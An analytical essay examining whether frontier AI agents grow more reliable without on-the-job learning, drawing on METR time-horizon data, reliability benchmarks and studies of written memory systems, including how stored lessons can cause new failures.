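METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, and the agent itself is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve to the results:

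$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

METR's two figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). They imply a b of about 0.81, which we can use to extend the curve to higher success rates.

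| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | 9 minutes | extrapolated |
| 95% | 4 minutes | extrapolated |
| 99% | half a minute | extrapolated |

The last row is very rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the table shows how far both published horizons are from the reliability tail, which begins at about 90%.

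Horizons have since grown very quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR extended its set of tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

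We can use this to estimate how reliability has changed on tasks of a fixed length. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours, and it fails about 5% of one-hour tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-5. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which supports using the same shape. However, some readers of its data noticed the 50% horizon rising faster than the 80% horizon in early 2026. If that continued, the failure rate has fallen by less than this estimate.

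The horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its previous set, and it considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The November set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

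Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore move its 80% horizon a long way within that range, which includes GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes.

Even so, the growth is strong evidence against the idea that agents can't become much more reliable without learning on the job. It is only weak evidence against Patel's argument, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained. Its two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. The horizons therefore show that agents have become much better at the work a person could do on their first day, but they don't show how far agents would lag behind an experienced colleague after a hundred days.

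### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues seem to have found the stall that a general version of the argument predicts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 26 customer-service requests from τ-bench, whose answers other researchers had verified, and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

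But this doesn't mean that the number of failures stopped falling. The researchers designed their scores to be independent of accuracy, and the score for consistent outcomes shows what that involves. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, the score is

$$C = \text{average over tasks of } (2p - 1)^2$$

An agent scores 0.64 whether it succeeds 90% of the time on every task or only 10%. If it improves from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to zero. If the bank's agent handled disputes in the wrong order every time, it would get a perfect score for that task. The formula may also help explain why smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones, since a model that reliably fails is consistent.

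All the models produced inconsistent outcomes when they repeated a task, although each attempt started from the same information. Many were also sensitive to rewording, such as a customer asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent that succeeds with one wording and fails with the other evidently has the knowledge it needs. These results favour Greenblatt's explanation, but only moderately, because the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do and neither involves much local knowledge that an agent could lack.

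Models improved less at flagging doubtful cases, which would help a bank cope with the remaining failures. Newer models' stated confidence was closer, on average, to how often they were right. On τ-bench, they had also generally become better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, but on GAIA they had not noticeably improved at this, and some of the latest were worse.

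### Succeeding every time

Unlike the consistency score, pass^k counts only successes. On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.2 solved about 9% of the business tasks in all 20 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, has a pass^20 of 46.9%. The formula behind the later figure slightly overstates it, but the increase is still roughly fivefold, and neither model could learn between attempts. This is the clearest evidence here that reliability can rise a great deal without on-the-job learning.

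Astra's remaining failures also seem to be of a different kind from GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on about three quarters of the tasks, and many of its failures looked like slips. Astra's failures mostly recur on the same tasks. Its average success rate is 58.3%, only 11 points above its pass^20, so it must succeed almost every time on nearly half of the tasks and fail most of its attempts at the rest.

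This is what Patel's side would expect if better models make fewer occasional mistakes and their remaining failures come from missing knowledge. But recurring failures can have other causes. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. About two thirds of its failures were therefore on tasks it never solved, even though those tasks require no knowledge of a particular workplace. Thinkingbox involves company policies, so missing knowledge is a more plausible cause there. Astra's results somewhat support Patel's view of what kind of failures remain, but they don't show whether the agent failed because it didn't know a rule or because it couldn't do the task.

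An agent's average success rate can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu found that extra reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success on Thinkingbox in all five areas of business, with gains ranging from 4 percentage points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. But while its success rate rose on 291 tasks, it fell on 126. Many of these changes may be due to chance, since only 164 of the 417 were statistically significant. Still, a bank that installs a better model may find that it mishandles some requests the old one got right. Employees who had learned which of the old agent's work to check would then have to learn this again for the new one.

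### Work inside a company

For tasks that depend more on local knowledge, the most useful figures come from AI companies' own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and the agents were succeeding more often. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

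Agents' reliability varied widely by task in OpenAI's figures from November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI also said its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

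The writer and investor Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to compare the two kinds of task at 80% success. By Faisal's account of his figures, the horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates on METR's scale for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. He extrapolated his estimates on METR's scale from the models' scores on a general index of capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a large gap would probably remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

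Fast progress on self-contained tasks and slow progress at work is the pattern that Patel's argument predicts, and it is the best evidence for him in these comparisons. It is moderate evidence at most, because at least three other things could produce the same pattern:

- Real tasks are messier. METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Someone who knew the workplace well could find such tasks hard too.
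- Some real tasks may be impossible as stated. If 15% of them are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon much shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length.
- Employees delegate harder tasks as agents improve, as OpenAI says its researchers do. Two tasks can take a person the same time and differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so a slowly growing horizon may hide faster improvement.

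Agents succeeded at 79% of OpenAI's tasks that involved checking a training run and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, though both kinds involve the company's own systems. This difference doesn't settle the matter either, because the coding might require more local knowledge or might just be harder programming.

Results on METR's new judgment tasks suggest that local knowledge explains only part of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's own researchers, who considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation that METR would want depends partly on knowing METR, so an employee's experience might well help. But the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, without working there.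 In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task has little to do with knowledge of a workplace, so poor judgment is a better explanation. There are too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them.

To separate these causes, a company could give two successive models the same real tasks, with and without a briefing from an experienced employee. If the briefing removed most of the failures, missing local knowledge would be the main problem. If it helped the newer model much less than the older one, better models would be obtaining more of that knowledge without help.

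### What newer models owe to earlier ones

The natural experiment has a confound, because developers can train a new model partly on records of how people used earlier ones. A frozen model used at the bank may therefore have already been trained on records from thousands of other workplaces. Better results would still show that an agent can become more reliable without learning on its own job, but not that experience is unnecessary, since the improvement may come from those records. This confound probably matters more for common software and ordinary customer requests than for a rule that only one bank has.

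Better harnesses, the software around a model, may also account for some of the improvement. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it to fix spurious failures, so its horizons reflect both the model and the harness. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark for all 15 models, which better separates the models' effect from the harness's, but a harness that suits one model may limit another.

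## Whether written memory makes agents more reliable

Patel and his critics disagree about whether written notes can teach an agent enough. Since mid-2026, several groups have tested agents with and without memory on the same problems, which provides fairly direct evidence on this question.

### From a failure to a useful note

When the bank's agent takes the dispute and the credit limit in the wrong order, a note can prevent the next such failure only if every one of these steps works:

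1. The harness records the episode, including the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the bank's responses.
2. Feedback arrives. Somebody or something establishes that the outcome was wrong, and perhaps also supplies the right answer.
3. A model, usually the agent's own, distils the record and the feedback into a lesson, such as "apply for the limit before filing the dispute".
4. The harness stores the lesson where a later search can find it.
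5. When another customer asks for the same two things, the agent or the harness retrieves the lesson and puts it into the context.
6. The model recognises that the lesson applies and follows it.

Retention, r in the earlier model, is the chance that all six steps succeed. If recording and storing never fail but each of the other four steps works 90% of the time, r is only about 66%.

Memory systems differ mainly in how they distil and retrieve lessons. The simplest keeps the full history of earlier tasks in the context, without distilling or retrieving anything. This loses nothing until the context is full, but the model has to pick out what matters every time. A notepad is more compact: the model updates its own notes as it works, and the harness puts them at the start of the next step. The model can't later recover anything it left out of the notes.

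Mem0 automates the note-taking. It extracts individual memories at each step and retrieves the ones that seem most relevant to the next. ACE maintains a playbook, a structured collection of lessons that it extends after each task. ReasoningBank stores strategies drawn from both successes and failures. After the credit limit failure, Mem0 might store that a pending dispute blocks a limit increase, while ReasoningBank might store advice to check whether one request blocks another. According to Tablan and colleagues, ReasoningBank uses a language model to decide which attempts succeeded. It can therefore work without outside feedback, but only if the model judges the attempts correctly.

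### Four attempts at each banking task

The most relevant test used the simulated bank itself. Tablan and colleagues had an agent attempt each of the 97 tasks four times and left its memory on between attempts. The agent tried every task once before it tried any a second time. It could search the bank's policy documents with or without memory, so the comparison measures what memory adds to ordinary document search. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that sells Spark, the memory system in the test, though they published their software and the result of every attempt.

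During a conversation the agent could search its memory but not add to it, so it could not store a mistake it was confident about. After the conversation it received feedback and wrote a rule in the form "when the customer does this, then do that". The feedback was either a one-bit verdict or a full correction. With the verdict, the agent learned only whether the outcome was right, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. With the full correction, it also received the list of correct actions after each failure and a comparison with its own. If the rule it then wrote omitted a decisive detail, such as the name of a card, the software rejected the rule and made the agent write another.

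| Model | Feedback | Tasks passed, first attempt | Tasks passed, fourth attempt | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | no memory | 6 | 7 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Mistral Large | one-bit verdict | 5 | 14 | 0.103 | 0.031 |
| Mistral Large | full correction | 9 | 23 | 0.170 | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no memory | 22 | 24 | 0.248 | 0.115 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | full correction | 26 | 48 | 0.397 | 0.165 |

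Both models learned something. With corrections, Sonnet 5 passed almost twice as many tasks on its fourth attempt as on its first. Its results hardly changed without memory.

The results depended heavily on how detailed the feedback was. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With memory, it solved 22 of these at least once when it received full corrections, but only 5 when it was told only whether it was right or wrong. An agent told only that it was wrong still has to find the right answer. A real bank could often give only this limited feedback, because a customer who complains doesn't usually list the actions the agent should have taken. Supplying full corrections takes expert work, although less than if a person also had to write the notes.

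Without memory, Sonnet 5 failed 291 of its 387 recorded attempts (a technical fault lost one more). It failed all four attempts at 57 of the tasks, which account for 228 of the failures, or about 78%. Most of its failures therefore recurred, as Patel's argument requires, and memory might fix failures of this kind.

Missing knowledge is only one possible reason for a recurring failure. In the benchmark's easiest setting, the agent's instructions include the documents that matter for each task, yet even the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time. A full correction gives more help because it states the right actions, so the agent doesn't have to work them out from the documents. Even so, Sonnet 5 passed only 22 of those 57 tasks on its fourth attempt, up from 4 on its first.

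### Why pass^4 hides the learning

Memory may have made Mistral Large more reliable even though its pass^4 was 0.031 in all three conditions, because pass^4 gives no credit for a task that the agent learns only after failing it once. If the agent fails once and then succeeds three times, the task contributes 3/4 to pass^1, 1/2 to pass^2, 1/4 to pass^3 and nothing to pass^4. With full corrections, Mistral Large passed 9 of the 97 tasks on its first attempt, so its pass^4 could not have exceeded about 0.093 even if it had passed every later attempt.

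For the same reason, Sonnet 5's higher pass^4 can't come from learning from its failures. The score rose from 0.115 to 0.165 because the agent with memory passed 16 tasks on every attempt, including the first, instead of 11. The agent also saved rules after successes, which may have helped it repeat them. But luck could also explain the increase, since the agent with memory passed four more tasks on the first attempt than the agent without it.

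A fairer measure leaves out the first attempt. Sonnet 5 passed all of the last three attempts on 29 of the 97 tasks with corrections, compared with 15 without memory. Mistral Large did so on 10 tasks with corrections and 3 without memory. Memory about doubled the number of tasks that Sonnet 5 could do repeatedly and roughly tripled it for Mistral Large. Even with corrections, Sonnet 5 failed at least one of the last three attempts on 68 tasks.

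Agents also sometimes failed a task they had just passed. After a success, Sonnet 5 passed the same task again 83% of the time with memory and 70% without. The rate without memory is high because that agent mostly succeeded at the same few tasks. Some of the failures with memory were probably slips, and in others the agent may have found the wrong rule.

### Lessons that stayed with their tasks

Sonnet 5 still failed 49 of the 97 tasks on the fourth attempt, although it had received an error-free correction after every failure. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback arrives late, is sometimes wrong and is often missing, so a company should expect worse results from the same system.

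The lessons also didn't noticeably help with other tasks. By the time the agent first attempted the last task, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because success at each task depends on a rule specific to that task. If so, a more varied memory would not have helped either. A real bank's requests probably have more in common than these tasks do, but the study provides no evidence that an agent would benefit from this.

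Since each note contains the correct actions for one task, the memory might be little more than an answer key. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves slightly differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation. They also found that each model could use the other's notes. But both models worked on the same 97 tasks, so this finding shows that a different model can understand the notes, not that they help with a new kind of request.

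The exchange is more useful for separating how well a model writes notes from how well it uses them. The table shows each model's success rate with no notes, with its own notes (on the fourth attempt), and with the other model's finished notes.

| Model reading the notes | No notes | Notes by Mistral Large | Notes by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 24% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 31% | 49% |

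Both models did better with Sonnet 5's notes, even though the corrections in both sets came from the same source, and Sonnet 5 did better than Mistral Large with either set. These are single runs, so small differences mean little. But one model scored 49% with Sonnet 5's notes and 31% with the other set, which suggests that a weak model can make a good correction less useful by writing it down badly.

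### Plain history against dedicated memory systems

Tablan and colleagues tested one product on one kind of work, while Asawa and colleagues compared several memory systems on six kinds in Continual Learning Bench. Agents fix 19 bugs in two Python projects, map the transmitters in 90 radio scans, estimate survival from 20 sets of medical data, answer 40 questions about a database, play 120 hands of poker, and forecast a furniture retailer's sales 12 times.

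These tasks score success on different scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the most the agent could have gained:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without it}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without it}}$$

In the database task, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer with no queries scores 1, each query lowers that score by 1/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.1 out of 40 with experience and 8.2 without. It therefore gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, a normalised gain of about 44%. Halfway through the task, the database changes so that a new column holds the current electronics prices. The old column remains, so an agent that relies on its notes may read the wrong one. The 44% includes the questions after this change, so it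 already reflects any harm from outdated notes.

The highest average gain across the six tasks was 25.4%, by Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history. The maximum is often out of reach. To get full marks in the database task, for example, an agent would have to answer even the first question without looking at the database. It is hard to tell whether 25% is poor until people have done the same tasks, and the benchmark's developers are working on that for some of the tasks.

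The scores also mix reliability with speed, so an agent that always answered correctly would still show a gain if it came to need fewer queries. In the database task, at least some of the gain was in reliability, because the agent with the highest average gain often scored zero on questions when it started afresh.

Plain history beat most of the dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4 as the model throughout, its gain was 20.1%, against 20.2% for Mem0, 8.6% for ACE and 7.8% for the notepad. ACE also cost over three times as much to run as plain history. But the ranking is not very stable. On the public leaderboard, Asawa and colleagues put Mem0 slightly ahead of plain history, at 22.4% to 18.9%, and the notepad at 15.6%. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems and none of the newer models. ACE did poorly in both versions, but the notepad's poor result may not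 hold up.

Gains also varied greatly between tasks. Agents learned most in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, where they could accumulate stable facts such as how fast sales grow or which channels are in use. They learned little from the medical studies, where each dataset is biased in a different way and the agent has to combine them. With GPT-5.4, plain history produced no clear gain in fixing bugs, though Mem0 produced some. This pattern roughly fits Nesov's distinction between remembering a workplace and acquiring a skill, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so they don't test it cleanly.

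Plain history's success may also depend on the test's length. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) described its tasks as medium-length and said they may not have tested the limits of plain history. The longest task has 120 short hands of poker, and a bank's agent would produce more text than that in a morning.

### Games with hidden rules

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 20 text games they had invented, so the agents couldn't know the rules from training. Some rules contradict common sense. In one game, a worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. An agent plays each game five or ten times and gets a score after each attempt.

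We can calculate each memory system's gain by subtracting the average score of the study's agent that forgets everything between attempts. Besides ReasoningBank, the study covers Reflexion, which writes short reflections after each attempt; EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions; and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures only from successful attempts. The table also includes gains for GPT-5.4 in Continual Learning Bench. The first column of figures gives percentages of the possible gain, and the other two give points of average score, so the sizes are comparable only within a column.

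| Memory | Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 | Learn2Play Bench, Kimi K3 | Learn2Play Bench, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | – | – |
| ACE | 8.6% | – | – |
| Notepad | 7.8% | – | – |
| EvoTest | – | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Reflexion | – | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| ReasoningBank | – | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | – | 5.1 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agents can learn better from complete records than from summaries, because they can go back to the evidence when an earlier conclusion turns out to be wrong. The results for Kimi K3 support this, but those for Opus 5 are more mixed, since full history did worse than both EvoTest and Reflexion. Perhaps a stronger model loses less information when it summarises. Agent Workflow Memory did worst with both models, possibly because it doesn't learn from failures.

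General-purpose coding harnesses, which let the model decide when to look back at earlier feedback or write a program to check an idea, did better than any of these systems. Opus 5 averaged 53.8 points with OpenCode and 62.3 with Claude Code, compared with 51.3 with EvoTest. These harnesses also help an agent play well from the start, so not all of the difference comes from memory.

The games are one of the few direct comparisons with people. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and Li and colleagues selected the five with the highest peak scores in each. These players improved by an average of 17.1 points between their early and late attempts, compared with 27.1 for Opus 5 with Claude Code and 23.0 for the newer Opus 5.5 with OpenCode. The best player in each game still reached a higher peak than any agent, at 84.3 against 81.8 for Opus 5 with Claude Code. The players also varied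 their strategies more than the agents did. After a bad attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

This is evidence against the strongest version of Patel's claim, that agents hardly learn from experience at all. They can improve as much as capable people over a handful of attempts when each attempt is scored immediately and accurately. But a job lasts for months, and much of its feedback is late or missing, so the result may not apply in the workplace.

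Unlike the banking tasks, the games also show that lessons can help in new situations. In half of the games, the characters or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. With these changes, Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points per attempt, but Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some agents had memorised the position of a good choice on a menu, which didn't help once the menu changed.

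An agent can also know the rules and still fail. In one game, an agent assigns rooms at a haunted inn, where each guest has to avoid certain rooms. Opus 5 stated the rules correctly but gave early guests the first safe room it found, which left a later guest without one. It planned better on the next attempt. A note containing only the rules would not have prevented the failure, because Opus 5 already knew them.

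### Linked assignments in professional work

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments, or levels, done in order. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It first lists the bug fixes in newer versions, then uses its list to explain a faulty counter, adapt a fix, check the design's security and write a notice for customers. To pass a level, the agent must meet all its criteria, about 27 on average. If it fails, all later levels in the task count as failures too.

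The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. This figure understates its reliability because it includes levels the agent never reached. It passed 286 of the 378 levels it reached, or about 76%.

To study feedback, the researchers ran every system twice. In one run, agents could submit their work once per level and received no explanation of their mistakes. In the other, agents that failed were told which category of criteria they had missed and could revise and resubmit their work. Feedback and the chance to resubmit raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. The largest rise was 13.2 points, for Sonnet 5 with Claude Code.

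However, these rises do not measure memory. An agent can use feedback to revise its work on the current task without retaining anything for the next one, and a second attempt would help even an agent that ignored the feedback. Every system also kept its memory between tasks in both runs, so there is no control without memory. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a separate run in which the harness starts each task afresh.

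Two further tests suggest that newer models make better use of notes, though neither provides much detail. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a notes file improved the model's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it had improved Opus 4.8's. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and a ratio doesn't show how large either improvement was. Epoch AI runs a game benchmark that gives an agent eight practice rounds before two that count. It also measures how much the practice helps, but since September 2026 it has analysed those results internally instead of publishing them as charts.

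### How much retention these results imply

Only the banking study allows a rough estimate of r, because it recorded what happened to each task after a correction. With memory, Sonnet 5 failed 71 tasks on its first attempt. It passed 16 of these on the second attempt, 24 on the third and 30 on the fourth. Some would have come right by luck. Without memory, it failed 75 tasks on its first attempt and passed 9 of them on the second, 12 on the third and 9 on the fourth. Taking out the successes that would have happened anyway gives, for the fourth attempt,

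$$r \approx \frac{30/71 - 9/75}{1 - 9/75} \approx 0.34$$

The same calculation for the second attempt gives about 0.12. So one correction prevented roughly one repeat failure in eight, and up to three corrections prevented about one in three. In the earlier example, where an agent without learning fails 11% of its jobs, an r of 0.34 would lower the failure rate to about 7.6% after 10,000 jobs. That would help the bank somewhat, but someone would still have to check every request.

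In a real workplace, r could be lower or higher than this estimate. The corrections were free of errors and the tasks were repeated almost unchanged, so r would probably be lower in ordinary jobs. But the simulated bank is unusually hard, and many of the failures may reflect a lack of ability that notes can't fix. An agent that already handles 95% of its requests might have a higher r, especially for simple rules like the one about disputes. The estimate also rose with each correction, so an agent that keeps getting good feedback should gradually do better than a single value of r implies.

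Retention also depends on the model. The fourth-attempt calculation gives an r of about 0.17 for Mistral Large, half of Sonnet 5's, with the same memory system and source of corrections. This fits Greenblatt's view that learning on the job depends partly on intelligence, and it gives Lambert and Mowshowitz some reason to expect written memory to work better as models improve. Since one model can use another's notes, a bank that starts keeping notes now could still use them after it installs a better model.

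## How stored lessons cause new failures

Memory can also make an agent fail at requests it used to handle. A note about one kind of dispute may mislead the bank's agent on another kind, and this doesn't show in the average score as long as the note corrects more failures than it causes. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measure separately how often memory turns a failure into a success and how often it turns a success into a failure, which they call regression.

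Researchers collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases, correct but unsuited to the situation in 41, and misused by the agent in 45. In the remaining 28, the memory held a better item than the one the agent followed. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory, and many were probably slips that memory didn't cause. Even an agent that retried tasks without memory failed 9.7% of those it had mostly solved before.

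### When one lesson does net harm

The bank's agent can illustrate the trade-off, again with invented numbers. It has stored the lesson "apply for the limit before filing the dispute". Suppose the bank treats fraud differently, and the agent must file a fraud dispute first because this blocks further charges. Every day, 10 customers bring an ordinary dispute and ask for a higher limit. The agent gets 8 of these wrong without the lesson and 2 with it, so the lesson prevents 6 failures. Another 30 customers report fraud and ask for a higher limit, and the agent used to get all of these right. If it now misapplies the lesson to a share m of them, then

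$$\text{change in daily failures} = 30m - 6$$

The lesson does net harm if m is above 20%. At 10% the agent makes three fewer mistakes a day, and at 30% it makes three more.

The tradeoff between fixing old failures and causing new ones gets worse as agents improve, because they have fewer failures left to fix. An agent that succeeds at 95% of its tasks has 19 successes for every failure. If memory fixes a third of the failures, turning about 1.8% of the successes into failures is enough to cancel the benefit.

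A lesson can also raise an agent's average success rate while making the agent less reliable. Suppose an agent always solves 19 of 20 tasks and always fails the last. A lesson fixes that task completely, but causes the agent to fail one time in ten on four of the others. The average success rate rises from 95% to 98%, but the number of tasks the agent always solves falls from 19 to 16.

| Measure | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
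|---|---|---|
| Average success | 95% | 98% |
| pass^4 | 95% | 93% |
| pass^20 | 95% | 82% |

The bank's staff might have known to check the one task that always failed. The new failures are rarer, but they occur at random among requests that nobody had needed to check.

Lee and colleagues' results for online-shop customer service suggest that this is a practical concern. Their agent succeeded at 86.8% of requests without memory and at 82.5% to 86.4% with three existing memory systems. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they don't prove that memory made the agent worse, but none of the systems raised its success rate.

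### Copying old mistakes

Many agents store past cases and use the most similar ones as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new request resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent copies what it did before. If the bank's agent once approved a limit increase by mistake, it may approve the next similar request, store that case too, and then have two bad examples to copy.

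Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, each on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 stored cases.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
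| Cases checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with unhelpful cases deleted later | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

When the agents stored every case, two of them did clearly worse than if they had learned nothing. To confirm that errors in the stored cases were responsible, the researchers gave the driving agent the same cases but replaced its own paths with correct ones. Its results improved at once, and the improvement grew as the run went on.

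Checking cases before storing them more than made up for the loss, and deleting cases that had led to poor results helped further. But deletion helps only if the cases are judged well. When a language model decided which cases had been useful, deleting the others lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a very old model now, so newer models may copy less and judge better.

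An agent may write a bad rule again after the rule is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the records of what the agent did under the rule remain, and the agent may later draw the same lesson from them. Their only evidence for this loop is a correlation between earlier and later rules. They propose keeping the records of past tasks, writing fresh guidance for each new task, and discarding that guidance afterwards. Across their three models and three benchmarks, the average success rate was 41% without memory, 49% with stored rules, 54% with stored records and 60% with disposable guidance.

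### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Many memory systems revise their lessons after each task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves the lessons. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, each of which requires working out a hidden rule from examples. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved every puzzle.

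Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved may exaggerate the drop, since some of those successes could have been lucky. A larger test avoids most of this problem. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of memory updates. Without memory, it solved every puzzle at least once, but with the rewritten lessons it never solved 13 of them. The memory had therefore created the kind of repeatable failures it was meant to prevent.

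Newer models that managed their own memory also improved at first and then declined. By step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both 10 percentage points below their scores without memory, and GLM 5.2 had returned to its starting score. Claude Sonnet 5 had fallen 10 points from its peak but still scored 8 points higher than without memory.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update, to see which part of the process caused the damage.

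| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but rewrote none | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting stored lessons the most damaging single step, but forbidding it raised scores by only 6.8 points. Hiding the old lessons as well added another 20. Early mistakes seem to do much of their harm by influencing later lessons. Agents in Continual Learning Bench similarly kept early wrong beliefs about the database even after feedback contradicted them.

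### Similar cases and outdated rules

An accurate memory can mislead an agent if it comes from a different kind of task. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) trained an agent's memory on simulated household chores of the form "put X in Y", then on chores of the form "put a clean X in Y". The second kind also requires washing the object, a step missing from the stored examples of the first kind.

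An agent that stored full records succeeded at 80.5% of the cleaning chores when it had practised only those, and at 71.0% when it had practised the simpler chores first. Practising the simpler chores first lowered success by 26 points on the cleaning chores that the agent couldn't do without memory, but raised it slightly on the rest. Memory still helped overall, because the agent succeeded at only 54% without it.

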